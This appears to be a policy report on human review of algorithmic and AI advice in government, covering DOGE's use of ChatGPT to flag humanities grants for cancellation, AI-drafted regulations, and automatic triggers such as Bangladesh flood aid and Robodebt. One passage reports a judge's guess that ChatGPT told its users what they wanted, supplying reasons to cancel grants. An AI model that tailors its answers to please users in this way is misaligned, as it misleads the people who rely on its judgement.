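Office A has an excellent system and an attentive reviewer. In Office B, the review has no net benefit, because the reviewer spoils a good recommendation for every bad one they correct. A high rejection rate is just as ambiguous, since the Los Angeles caseworkers reported rejecting about 30% of suggestions whether their chatbot was mediocre or perfect.

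The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If 95% of recommendations are right and both kinds of error are equally harmful, a reviewer who catches every mistake but wrongly rejects one in 19 of the sound recommendations does no good overall. How officials respond to advice also depends on who is on duty and can change over time. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior call screeners in Allegheny consistently sent more reports for investigation than their junior colleagues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which Kentucky's judges first adjusted to the tool's advice and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

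To tell Office A from Office B, an agency needs to know which recommendations were right. For that, it needs a record of what happened afterwards, including in cases where staff took no action. Hospital records provided this in the child-protection trial because they covered children whether or not anyone had investigated. Without such a source, a department learns little about the families it doesn't investigate.

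Before Allegheny County introduced its screening tool, staff declined to investigate 27% of the cases rated highest-risk and investigated 48% of those rated lowest-risk, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county took this as a sign that decisions needed to be more consistent. But the figures show that staff were wrong only if the ratings were right, and staff may have known things that the data left out.

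An agency can also show the advice in a random selection of cases and withhold it in the rest, to learn whether the advice changes decisions and whether the changes help. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial of this kind with risk scores in criminal justice, which it presents as probably the first in the real world. As Grimon and Mills point out, the trial involved a single judge, so it could not separate the effect of the scores from that judge's habits. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, recommends randomly assigning the human advisers as well, and recording how they interpret each recommendation and how they respond. For policy recommendations, such a record would also show whether officials who rejected the advice disagreed with its forecast or its goal.

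### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that governments have relied on human review without checking that it works. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that training reduces automation bias without removing it.

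His larger objection is that the promise of review makes a bad system easier to adopt. An agency that doubts an algorithm's accuracy ought to improve it or drop it. If the agency can instead point to an official who can overrule the algorithm, it puts the algorithm into use without fixing its faults, and the official takes the blame for them.

Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the people who had used it, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective in the case, because they chose to put the system into use.

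He also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and then it has to be good enough to deserve that influence.

The child-protection trial is the best evidence against the claim that review does not work. Green also acknowledges that when a fault caused the Allegheny tool to show staff miscalculated scores, they overrode many of the errors. Some officials can therefore correct some systems, and it would be careless to assume that review generally fails or generally succeeds.

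The trial does not answer the objection about adoption, and it arguably supports Green's remedy. He wants an agency, before using a system, to show by experiment that its staff can oversee that system and then to get approval from the public or an elected body. The county's tool would have a good chance of passing such a test, while Poland's would probably have failed. Green adds that no reviewer, however skilled, can make up for a system's unjust purpose. For example, a recommendation to cut off water to the poorest streets first would be bad even if it were accurate.

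### Conditions for effective review

The most obvious condition is time, which the Polish clerks did not have. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks appeared to increase reliance on automated advice. More time may not be enough, and the social workers in the trial used the score well with only minutes for each decision. Neither that trial nor the Los Angeles experiment varied the time allowed, so they don't show how many minutes a reviewer needs.

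There is stronger support for giving reviewers information that the system lacks. A reviewer who sees only the system's data has to analyse it better than the system does, and that analysis is usually what the agency bought the system to do. The child-protection teams had the details of the new allegation and their own knowledge of the family, while the score was based on past records. Every team in that trial had this extra information, however, so the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered from the extra information they had. A water company's director may likewise know that a pumping station will close for repairs in July.

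Officials need to be able to use their formal authority to reject AI advice. Polish clerks had this authority but feared using it, while the social workers in the trial were free to decide either way. Many American judges have had full authority and used it badly, so authority alone does not produce good review. Paperwork can also influence the decision. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override, a practice that Green wants researchers to evaluate. If agreeing requires neither, a tired official has an incentive to agree. Asking for a sentence of explanation either way would remove that incentive. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they are accountable to others for their decisions.

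Officials can also record their own judgement before they see the advice. Experiments cited by Green found that this can improve the decisions people make with an algorithm. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* used the same sequence at two clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and then received a language model's comments. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, so writing a draft first did not stop them from revising it. The sequence also leaves a record of both plans, which allows them to be compared. At the clinics, doctors who had examined the same patients assessed both plans without knowing which was which. A water board could do the same by having each director write down a preferred measure, and the value they place on avoiding a shortage, before opening the system's report.

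Planted test cases show how well a reviewer tells wrong recommendations from sound ones, which an override rate alone can't show. An agency mixes recommendations it knows to be wrong with sound ones, counts how many of each the reviewer rejects, and withdraws the planted ones before they take effect. The Los Angeles experiment worked much like this, though in a survey rather than a working office. The fault in the Allegheny tool accidentally created a similar test with real cases. Neither shows whether regular testing makes reviewers more careful, which would be the main reason for an agency to keep doing it.

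The test would need a fairly large number of planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 might have a true success rate anywhere between 36% and 81%. A benefits office could plant that many in a month, but a water board that considers a ban once every few years would have to test its directors in exercises instead, using files from past summers in which someone has altered the forecast or left out the cheapest option.

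## AI screening and rule drafting in US federal agencies

In the spring of 2025, US government officials used ChatGPT to help choose which research grants to cancel. ChatGPT's role was advisory because it could not cancel a grant and the officials could ignore its answers. But its answers went straight into the lists of grants to cut, and the official legally in charge did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

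The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and similar subjects. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and writers sued, and on 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon of a federal court in New York ruled for them. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, she reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

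### From staff ratings to termination letters

At the NEH, expert panels normally review grant applications, staff make recommendations, a council of private citizens considers them, and the chairperson decides. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. Cancellations were very rare. One senior official could recall only a couple in about twenty years, and in those the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

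In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental justice, as far as the law allowed. In a second order, he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since Joe Biden took office in January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with these subjects, but the ratings did not end any grants.

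On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the office Trump created to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before that year. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

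Fox then looked for more grants to cut among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The standard prompt told it to answer factually in less than 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications or looked at the projects' websites.

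ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period. It also answered yes for an edition of laws inscribed in classical Rome and for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the men wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is a guess, and the prompt alone may explain the answers, since almost any project about people or their past relates to diversity "at all" if the prompt doesn't define diversity.

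Fox pasted the explanations word for word into his spreadsheets, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff ratings. Neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had kept after ChatGPT labeled it DEI. DOGE also cut grants without a DEI label because they dated from Biden's presidency. About 1,477 grants went on the cancellation lists, and 1,057 were cut as DEI. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

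Roughly 97% of the grants were cut, so most that got a yes from ChatGPT would have been cut anyway, and its answers probably changed the stated reasons more than the outcome. The high cut rate also makes automation bias a poor explanation for what Fox did. He testified that he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, and he defended its answers under questioning. He agreed with its yes for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873, because the film was "focused on a singular race". Training him to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped much, since he wanted the answers he got.

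### Who made the decision

Congress gave authority over the grants to the NEH's chairperson. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, received the final lists without being told where the explanations came from. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end, and he agreed that some of the explanations made no sense.

On 31 March, Fox told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top" to finish the job. Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. On 1 April, McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. Fox sent the termination letters under McDonald's name from an email account outside the agency. McDonald had allowed the use of his name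 but had not written the letters or typed the signature.

McDonald has since testified that he was the "final decider". McMahon did not accept this, because the emails contradicted it and McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived while similar ones had not. She found that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions. The two men ended the grants, not ChatGPT. They chose the tool, adopted its answers and overruled the acting chairman, and Fox wrote the prompt and sent the letters.

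DOGE was supposed to be an adviser too. The president's orders assigned its teams to advise agency heads, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". In practice the roles were reversed, and McDonald could only recommend that DOGE spare a grant. He had even less power than an official who can stop a default action by objecting in time. McDonald objected to some of the cuts before most of the letters went out, and DOGE made those cuts anyway.

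### What the court's rulings say about AI

The court found the cancellations unlawful on several grounds, and the use of ChatGPT mattered much more to some than to others.

| Ruling | Reason | Role of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE had no authority to end the grants | Congress had given it no power over them | Minor: part of the evidence that DOGE controlled the lists |
| The cuts discriminated by viewpoint, against the First Amendment | The government cut private work because it associated the work with DEI | Substantial, but the staff ratings, the spreadsheets and DOGE's public statements pointed the same way |
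| The cuts discriminated by political association, also against the First Amendment | The government targeted grants because they came from the Biden years | None |
| The cuts denied equal protection, against the Fifth Amendment | The government used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose grants | Central, along with Fox's list of search terms and his testimony |

ChatGPT's explanations helped the equal protection claim because they often named the characteristic that had led to the label. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because the series would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a project that offered forums on war literature to veterans and serving members of the military and, separately, to the public in West Texas, because the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon found hundreds of explanations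 showing that the label rested solely on race, gender or another protected trait. An official skimming the same descriptions might have made the same choices without writing down a reason for each.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination of this kind. McMahon rejected that argument, holding that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in an official action, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Ben Green worries that governments blame human reviewers for a machine's faults. Here the government tried to blame the machine for its officials' choices, but under this ruling it is responsible in either case.

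None of the rulings makes it unlawful to use AI to screen grants. If Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application and cut the same grants for the same reasons, they would still have acted without authority and discriminated by viewpoint. A more accurate model would not have made the cuts lawful either, since McMahon held that the government could not cut grants because of their DEI labels, whether or not the labels were correct.

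The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from cutting the grants again on the same grounds, but did not order immediate payment. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The appeal could overturn any of these rulings. The plaintiffs also have a separate appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programmes, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026) said after the judgment.

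### The duty to give reasons

American agencies must be able to explain their decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can overturn agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its actions. The Transportation Department lost because it had not properly explained why it scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The duty therefore applies to repealing a rule as well as to making one.

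Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency relied on at the time and do not let its lawyers supply better ones later. The reasons also have to be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation was contrived.

To apply these rules, a court needs to see the material that the decision-makers used. ChatGPT's role in the NEH case became known because the court required the government to produce that material. The government first produced only 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete and ordered the government to hand over the rest. The additional documents, about 3,700 of them, revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. People who lost their grants could not have learned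 this from the letters ending them. The version McMahon quotes refers to the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but doesn't mention DEI or ChatGPT.

She did not decide whether the government had broken the Administrative Procedure Act. Recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. The case therefore does not settle whether a 20-word explanation from a chatbot can satisfy the duty to give reasons. It seems unlikely to do so when nobody has read the application, the most obvious relevant data.

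### Using AI to repeal and write regulations

People affected by general rules have protections that the NEH's grant recipients did not get. To make, change or repeal a regulation, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, consider them, and explain its final decision. This process, called *notice and comment*, gives people a chance to find mistakes before a rule takes effect, but agencies can skip it when they have "good cause".

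DOGE also wanted to use AI to write much of the paperwork for repealing federal rules. A leaked DOGE presentation, first reported by The Washington Post in July 2025, set a goal of eliminating half of all federal regulations, according to ProPublica. The presentation described an AI tool that "automatically drafts all submission documents for attorneys to edit".

Deciding whether to repeal a rule takes more work than editing a draft. A lawyer can correct every false statement in a draft without asking whether the rule should be repealed, especially if someone has already set a target of repealing half the rules. An agency also cannot justify a repeal by citing the target. The Transportation Department, for example, could not have defended repealing the airbag rule by saying it needed to repeal half its rules. A draft has no effect until the agency adopts it, so the number of documents the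 tool produces is a poor measure of deregulation.

The Transportation Department plans to write regulations with its own version of Gemini, Google's AI model. In December 2025 it demonstrated the plan to more than 100 employees, ProPublica reported. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The presenter took a topic from the audience and had Gemini write a proposed rule. The result looked like the usual document, but one employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Models have improved since then, so the omission is probably better evidence of how carefully the department prepared its demonstration than of what AI can do today.

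At a meeting the following month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a goal of 30 days from an idea to a complete draft ready for review by the White House's regulatory office. He said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft from Gemini. He wanted rules that were "good enough," not perfect or even very good. By then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not yet published it.

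The main argument for the plan is speed. Complex regulations can take months or years to write, and people may be hurt while they wait for a safety rule. Much of the text is routine, so if AI drafted it, experienced staff could spend their time on the difficult parts. If Gemini produced a draft in 20 minutes, people would have nearly all of the 30 days in Zerzan's timetable to check it. Defenders can also point out that an AI-written proposal still has to go through notice and comment, and that a court can strike down the final rule. Some outside experts told ProPublica that AI could be useful as a kind of research assistant, with plenty of supervision and openness about its use.

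Critics reply that the department may not have enough people to do the checking. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office. Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone", which suggests that he wanted many more rules as well as faster ones. Suppose an office has ten lawyers who can each spend 150 hours a month on drafts. If AI lets the office increase its output from five drafts a month to fifty, the time available for each falls from 300 hours to 30. The public faces the same problem, because a pilots' union or a pipeline safety group has to find time to read every proposal that affects it.

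Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules, and warned that people would get hurt. Current models are more capable than the comparison implies, but his worry about safety does not depend on it. A fluent draft can contain a mistake that only a specialist would notice, and the experiments with caseworkers in Los Angeles suggest that seeing a wrong answer can mislead people who would have been right on their own. Someone outside the department might catch the mistake during public comment, but only if they have the expertise and time to check the draft.

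The preamble to a rule is where an agency explains its decision and answers objections, so it is the part that courts examine when they ask whether the agency had good reasons. According to one employee, though, the presenter described most of the text in the department's preambles as "word salad" that Gemini could easily produce. A model can help officials write their reasons clearly if they have settled those reasons first. But if they choose a rule and then ask a model to justify it, they are doing much what Fox did with the grants.

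That would be harder to spot in a polished preamble than in a strange remark about a Dutch house. The prompts would be the best evidence, because they could show whether an official had asked for an analysis or a justification. The court saw the prompts in the NEH case, but a court hearing a challenge to a regulation might not, because agencies can often keep their internal drafts and discussions private.

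## Automatic triggers: acting on a forecast without a new decision

When officials set a trigger, they decide what to do before the forecast arrives, as when a water board sets its rule for summer hosepipe bans in January. Supporters argue that triggers save time in an emergency, treat similar cases the same way, and commit politicians to painful steps they would otherwise put off.

Schemes for flood aid in Bangladesh, pensions in Sweden and debt collection in Australia tested these arguments, though none of them used AI.

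| Scheme | What starts the action | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Flood aid in Bangladesh, 2020 | A forecast of high water in the Jamuna River | Computer models of weather and rivers, with a fixed threshold |
| Swedish public pensions | A fall in the system's assets below its liabilities | An arithmetic formula |
| Robodebt in Australia, 2015–2019 | A gap between the income people reported and an average of their tax records | Fixed rules in software |

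The schemes therefore show the effects of automatic implementation alone. An AI model could supply the river forecast in Bangladesh without changing how the rest of the scheme works.

### The cost-loss rule

Whoever designs a trigger has to decide how likely a disaster must be before it is worth acting. The cost-loss rule gives the answer:

act when p > C ÷ L

where p is the probability of the disaster, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avoid if the disaster came. Suppose an aid agency can spend $20 per household before a flood and so avoid $80 of flood loss. The threshold is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. At that probability the expected saving, a quarter of $80, exactly equals the cost. L covers only the loss that the aid prevents, so if a flood does $300 of damage and the aid prevents $80 of it, L is $80.

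The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose the agency acts 100 times on a forecast of 30%:

| Per household | Floods follow 30% of the time | Floods follow 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 activations | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Flood loss avoided | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| Average result of each activation | $4 gained | $8 lost |

With 20,000 households, the overconfident forecasts would waste $160,000 per activation. An official who reads each forecast might learn to distrust them, but an automatic trigger keeps releasing money until somebody changes it. The agency can correct for the error if it has good records. If the model always doubles the true chance of a flood, the agency should set the trigger at a stated probability of 50%.

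Even with perfect calibration, no flood follows 70 of the 100 activations, but the agency still saves money overall. A false alarm wastes $20, while a missed flood costs a net $60 (the $80 of avoidable loss minus the $20 saved by not acting). The threshold is low because of this difference, which also makes a count of false alarms a poor way to judge a trigger.

False alarms can also do other harm. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026) study the danger that repeated false alarms will make people in Japan distrust warnings and hesitate to evacuate. A designer who expects this effect should add it to C, which raises the threshold. The rule also assumes that a forecast does not change the event. This holds for rivers but not always for decision markets, where traders know that their prices will affect the choice of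 policy.

### The 2020 flood payments in Bangladesh

Aid organisations call this approach *anticipatory action*. They agree beforehand on a forecast, a plan and a source of money, so that help can arrive before the worst of the disaster. The first large pilot took place in July 2020 along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh.

The United Nations' emergency fund set aside $5.34 million, according to the pilot's plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020). The UN's emergency relief coordinator approved the plan on 26 June, eight days before the first relevant forecast, and the fund kept approval letters ready to send.

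The trigger had two stages, both tied to a gauging station at Bahadurabad:

1. *Readiness.* A forecast ten days ahead gives more than a 50% chance that the river's flow will pass 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days, a level expected once in five years. Agencies can then spend money on preparations, such as checking lists of recipients.
2. *Activation.* The Bangladeshi government's five-day forecast puts the water at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level. Agencies then send the cash and supplies.

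Splitting the trigger makes sense under the cost-loss rule because preparation costs little, so it can start on weaker evidence. If the second stage was never triggered, the agencies had to return any unspent money.

A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent checked the forecasts twice a day and told the agencies when a threshold had been crossed, but it had no say in whether to pay. The UN's senior official in the country could call a meeting to coordinate with the government, but according to the plan, there would be "no time or opportunity" to change the projects by then.

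The readiness forecast came on 4 July, and the fund made $5.2 million available within four hours, according to South Asia Monitor's *UN releases Bangladesh flood aid in record time* (2020). The activation forecast followed on 11 July. Three days later the World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, began sending 4,500 taka (about $53) to each household by mobile phone, enough for roughly two weeks' food. On average the cash arrived seven days before the water peaked in the recipient's area. In the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

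The Center for Global Development attributes the gain in speed to having money and triggers in place, so agencies no longer have to raise funds after people are already in need. But the trigger sped up only the decision to pay. The food agency reached 23,434 of the 55,500 households it had planned to reach. *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, from the Centre for Disaster Protection, attributes the shortfall to the short time for checking lists, slow subcontracting and Covid-19 restrictions. Seppo (2021), in *Bangladesh Rapid Response*, reports that agencies in the pilot directly reached 321,715 of a planned 390,000 people, counting every kind of aid.

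### What the early cash achieved

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,803 households that the food agency had picked to receive the cash with 2,235 that it had not, all from the same lists of vulnerable families. The agency could pay only through bKash, a mobile-money company, so families without a working bKash account missed out and became the comparison group.

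| Outcome | No early cash | Early cash |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate three meals the previous day, about three months later | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction from 0 to 10, about three months later | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The fall in hunger is the most striking result, but it comes from a smaller survey in which people recalled the flood five months later. By then the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in households that received the cash were eating better.

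This was not a randomised trial, and people with a working account may differ from their neighbours in ways the researchers could not measure. Recipients were slightly better educated, although welfare gains were similar among those with no schooling.

It is also unclear whether the money or its timing led people to prepare more. Only 60% of the comparison group had received an early warning, and people may have taken a sudden payment as a sign that a flood was coming. Pople and colleagues could not separate the effect of this warning from the effect of the money. If the warning explains most of the extra preparation, a text message might have achieved much of it at almost no cost.

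### False alarms, missed floods and late aid

The pilot's designers checked how the two stages would have worked in the past. Activation followed readiness in 40% of cases, readiness came without activation in 30%, and activation came without an earlier readiness signal in the remaining 30%. A readiness signal with no activation does little harm. Activation without readiness is more serious because it leaves agencies about five days to do everything, and according to the plan, some people might then receive help only after the flood.

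These figures compare one forecast with another, so they do not show how often the trigger would miss real floods or pay out when no flood came. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, a UN body, also checked both models against flood records going back to 1987. But a flood expected once in five years would have happened only about seven times from 1987 to 2020. Even if six of seven past activations had come before a severe flood, the true success rate could be anywhere between 42% and nearly 100%.

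If the true rate were 80%, the cost-loss rule would justify a $53 payment only if it prevented more than $66 of harm, excluding delivery costs. Pople and colleagues do not put a total value on the harm prevented. They argue that the forecasts in Bangladesh are accurate enough that the benefits probably outweigh the errors, and that cash helps poor families even in a year without a flood.

That second point can lower the threshold substantially. Suppose the $20 of aid in the earlier example does $10 of good even when no flood comes. The break-even probability then drops from 25% to about 14%, so acting on the overconfident forecasts, which came true 15% of the time, would roughly break even. For aid that is useless without a flood, such as sandbags, the threshold stays at 25%.

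The threshold is higher when early action is compared with aid after a flood. Suppose the same $20, spent promptly after the water arrives, would still avoid $50 of loss. An agency that waits never pays for a false alarm. Acting early is better only if the chance of a flood is above 40%, because the extra $30 of benefit in flood years has to cover the money wasted in years without a flood.

The Bangladeshi study had no group that received the same cash soon after the flood, so it cannot show whether paying earlier was better. In *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) reviewed evaluations from Bangladesh, Nepal, Mongolia and north-east Nigeria, the more recent of which compare aid given before a disaster with aid given after it. They found strong evidence that acting early can reduce short-term hardship, and that in many cases it helps families protect themselves.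 Anticipation Hub's *Beyond ‘Does it work?’* adds that results depend on the severity of the disaster, the size and structure of the payment, and whether people can do anything useful with it in time. Researchers mostly noticed these patterns after their studies were done and have seldom designed a study to test them.

Forecasting a flood's harm may be harder than forecasting the flood itself. *River Flood Impact Forecasting to Support Humanitarian Anticipatory Action* (Kobler, McCaughey and colleagues, 2026) compared modelled numbers of people affected with reported impacts. The model overestimated some impacts and underestimated others, and its ranking of floods by severity depended heavily on whether it included flood defences. A trigger based on those numbers would probably pay out for some minor floods and miss some serious ones.

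The UN fund used the approach again in Bangladesh in July 2024, releasing $6.2 million, according to Daily Sun's *UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh* (2024). The 2020 plan had guaranteed only one automatic payout in two years, so a payout for a second flood in that time would have required a new decision, however good the forecast. People affected by a flood that the trigger missed could still have received ordinary aid.

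### Sweden's pension brake

Sweden's main public pension uses today's contributions to pay today's pensioners, and keeps a reserve partly in shares. Sundén (2009), in *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis*, explains how the system reacts when it can no longer afford its promises. Each year officials calculate

balance ratio = (value of contributions + reserve funds) ÷ pensions owed

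If the ratio falls below 1, pensions and workers' pension rights grow more slowly than usual, or shrink, until the system is back in balance. Any later surplus goes towards restoring them to their old path. The adjustment is automatic so that restoring the balance doesn't depend on politicians, since cutting pensions is unpopular and easy to delay.

The brake first came on after the financial crash of 2008, when the reserve funds lost 21.3% and the ratio fell to 0.9672. That meant cutting pensions by 3.3% in 2010. Slow wage growth was already due to lower them by 1.3%, so pensioners faced a total cut of 4.6%, a year after a rise of 4.5%.

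Officials published the ratio in March 2009. Almost immediately the five parties behind the pension system began discussing how to soften the cut, and in October parliament changed the formula. It now valued the reserve funds at their average over three years instead of their current price, which spread the effect of the crash. Sundén gives the official projections at the time:

| Year | Change in pensions, original formula | Change in pensions, new formula |
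|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −4.6% | −3.0% |
| 2011 | −1.7% | −2.8% |
| 2012 | +0.8% | −0.5% |

By the end of the three years, pensions would have been about 5.5% lower under the original formula and 6.2% under the new one. Parliament had postponed the cuts and slightly increased their total, consistent with the Center for Retirement Research's (2011) point that adjusting more slowly now means adjusting more later.

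This counts against the argument that automatic rules bind politicians to prudent choices. The first time the rule was about to reduce pensions, they rewrote it within seven months. They had a respectable reason, since it is doubtful whether one bad autumn on the stock market should decide a pensioner's income. Several agencies objected that averaging would make the ratio a less accurate measure of the system's finances, and that a temporary slump would go on affecting pensions after it had ended. Both sides had a point, but it is telling that parliament discovered the flaw only when a cut was due.

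Still, the rule had some effect. Pensions were due to fall by 3.0% in a recession, and a parliament with no rule might not have cut them at all, though there is no way to know for certain. The rule clearly changed the default. Politicians could have avoided a cut by doing nothing if there had been no rule, but under it they had to pass a law in public, against the written objections of their own agencies. Settergren (2019), of the Swedish Pensions Agency, describes the brake as an attempt to manage the conflict between financial stability and "social stability", which is a more modest aim than binding parliament.

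How much a trigger constrains people also depends on how much time they have to change it. More than a year passed between the crash and the date of the cut, so parliament had plenty of time to act. In Bangladesh, the final forecast came days before the flood. In an emergency, people would have the least time to change a trigger or to correct a mistake.

Sweden has since added a trigger that works in the opposite direction to the brake. From 2027, the system will distribute part of its surplus when the balance ratio exceeds 1.15, IPE reports. The parties agreed on this in August 2025, when the latest ratio was already 1.1695. The threshold may be sensible, but they knew what it would pay out when they chose it.

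### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an automatic rule can go wrong on a large scale, although it judged individual cases and made no policy forecasts. It was meant to recover overpaid benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the government demanded money back unless the person could prove that they had not under-reported.

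The method assumes that people earn the same amount all year. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lose their job, and spend the next six months on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Tax records would show A$26,000 for the year, or A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would therefore infer that this person had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

Averaging was also part of the earlier process, which Meers, Durvasula and colleagues describe in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get records from the employer. Officers could average annual income only after trying every other means of finding the real figures. Their guidelines acknowledged that averaging could produce the wrong debt.

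The new system left people to find the records themselves, going back as far as six financial years. If they did not supply them in time, it used the average. Many had moved and never received the letter, and some could no longer contact their old employers. A default that takes effect unless an official objects at least relies on someone paid to watch for errors, but Robodebt relied on objections from the people who might owe the money.

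Removing the officers made the scheme faster. They could investigate about 20,000 cases a year, while the software sent about 20,000 letters a week. But the process lost the officers' search for evidence, and an official who only approved each calculated debt would not have replaced it. This fits the findings from child protection and the courts, where reviewers seem to help most when they have information that the system lacks.

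The software was too simple to count as AI. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, calls it "not technically an AI system". A better model might have detected that casual workers have uneven incomes, but it would still have lacked their payslips and needed a lawful way to calculate the debts.

Consistency is a common argument for automation, and the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists it among the benefits. Robodebt consistently applied the same false assumption to everyone, so its errors did not cancel out and fell most heavily on people with irregular work. The consistency did help afterwards, because the government could cancel every debt that used averaging without first working out which officer had made which mistake.

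### The inquiries and the compensation

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method broke social security law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later found the scheme to be "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

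Before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging in this way was unlawful, but the proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the advice. The Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled the department while the proposal was being drafted, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It cleared four other people of corruption. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

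The scheme had outside oversight, but that oversight failed. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating within the law, and the government kept running it for another two and a half years. Meers and colleagues, who worked in the Ombudsman's office, wrote in July 2017 that the debts were accurate based on the information available to the department. They missed the main fault, that the department had stopped collecting the information it needed.

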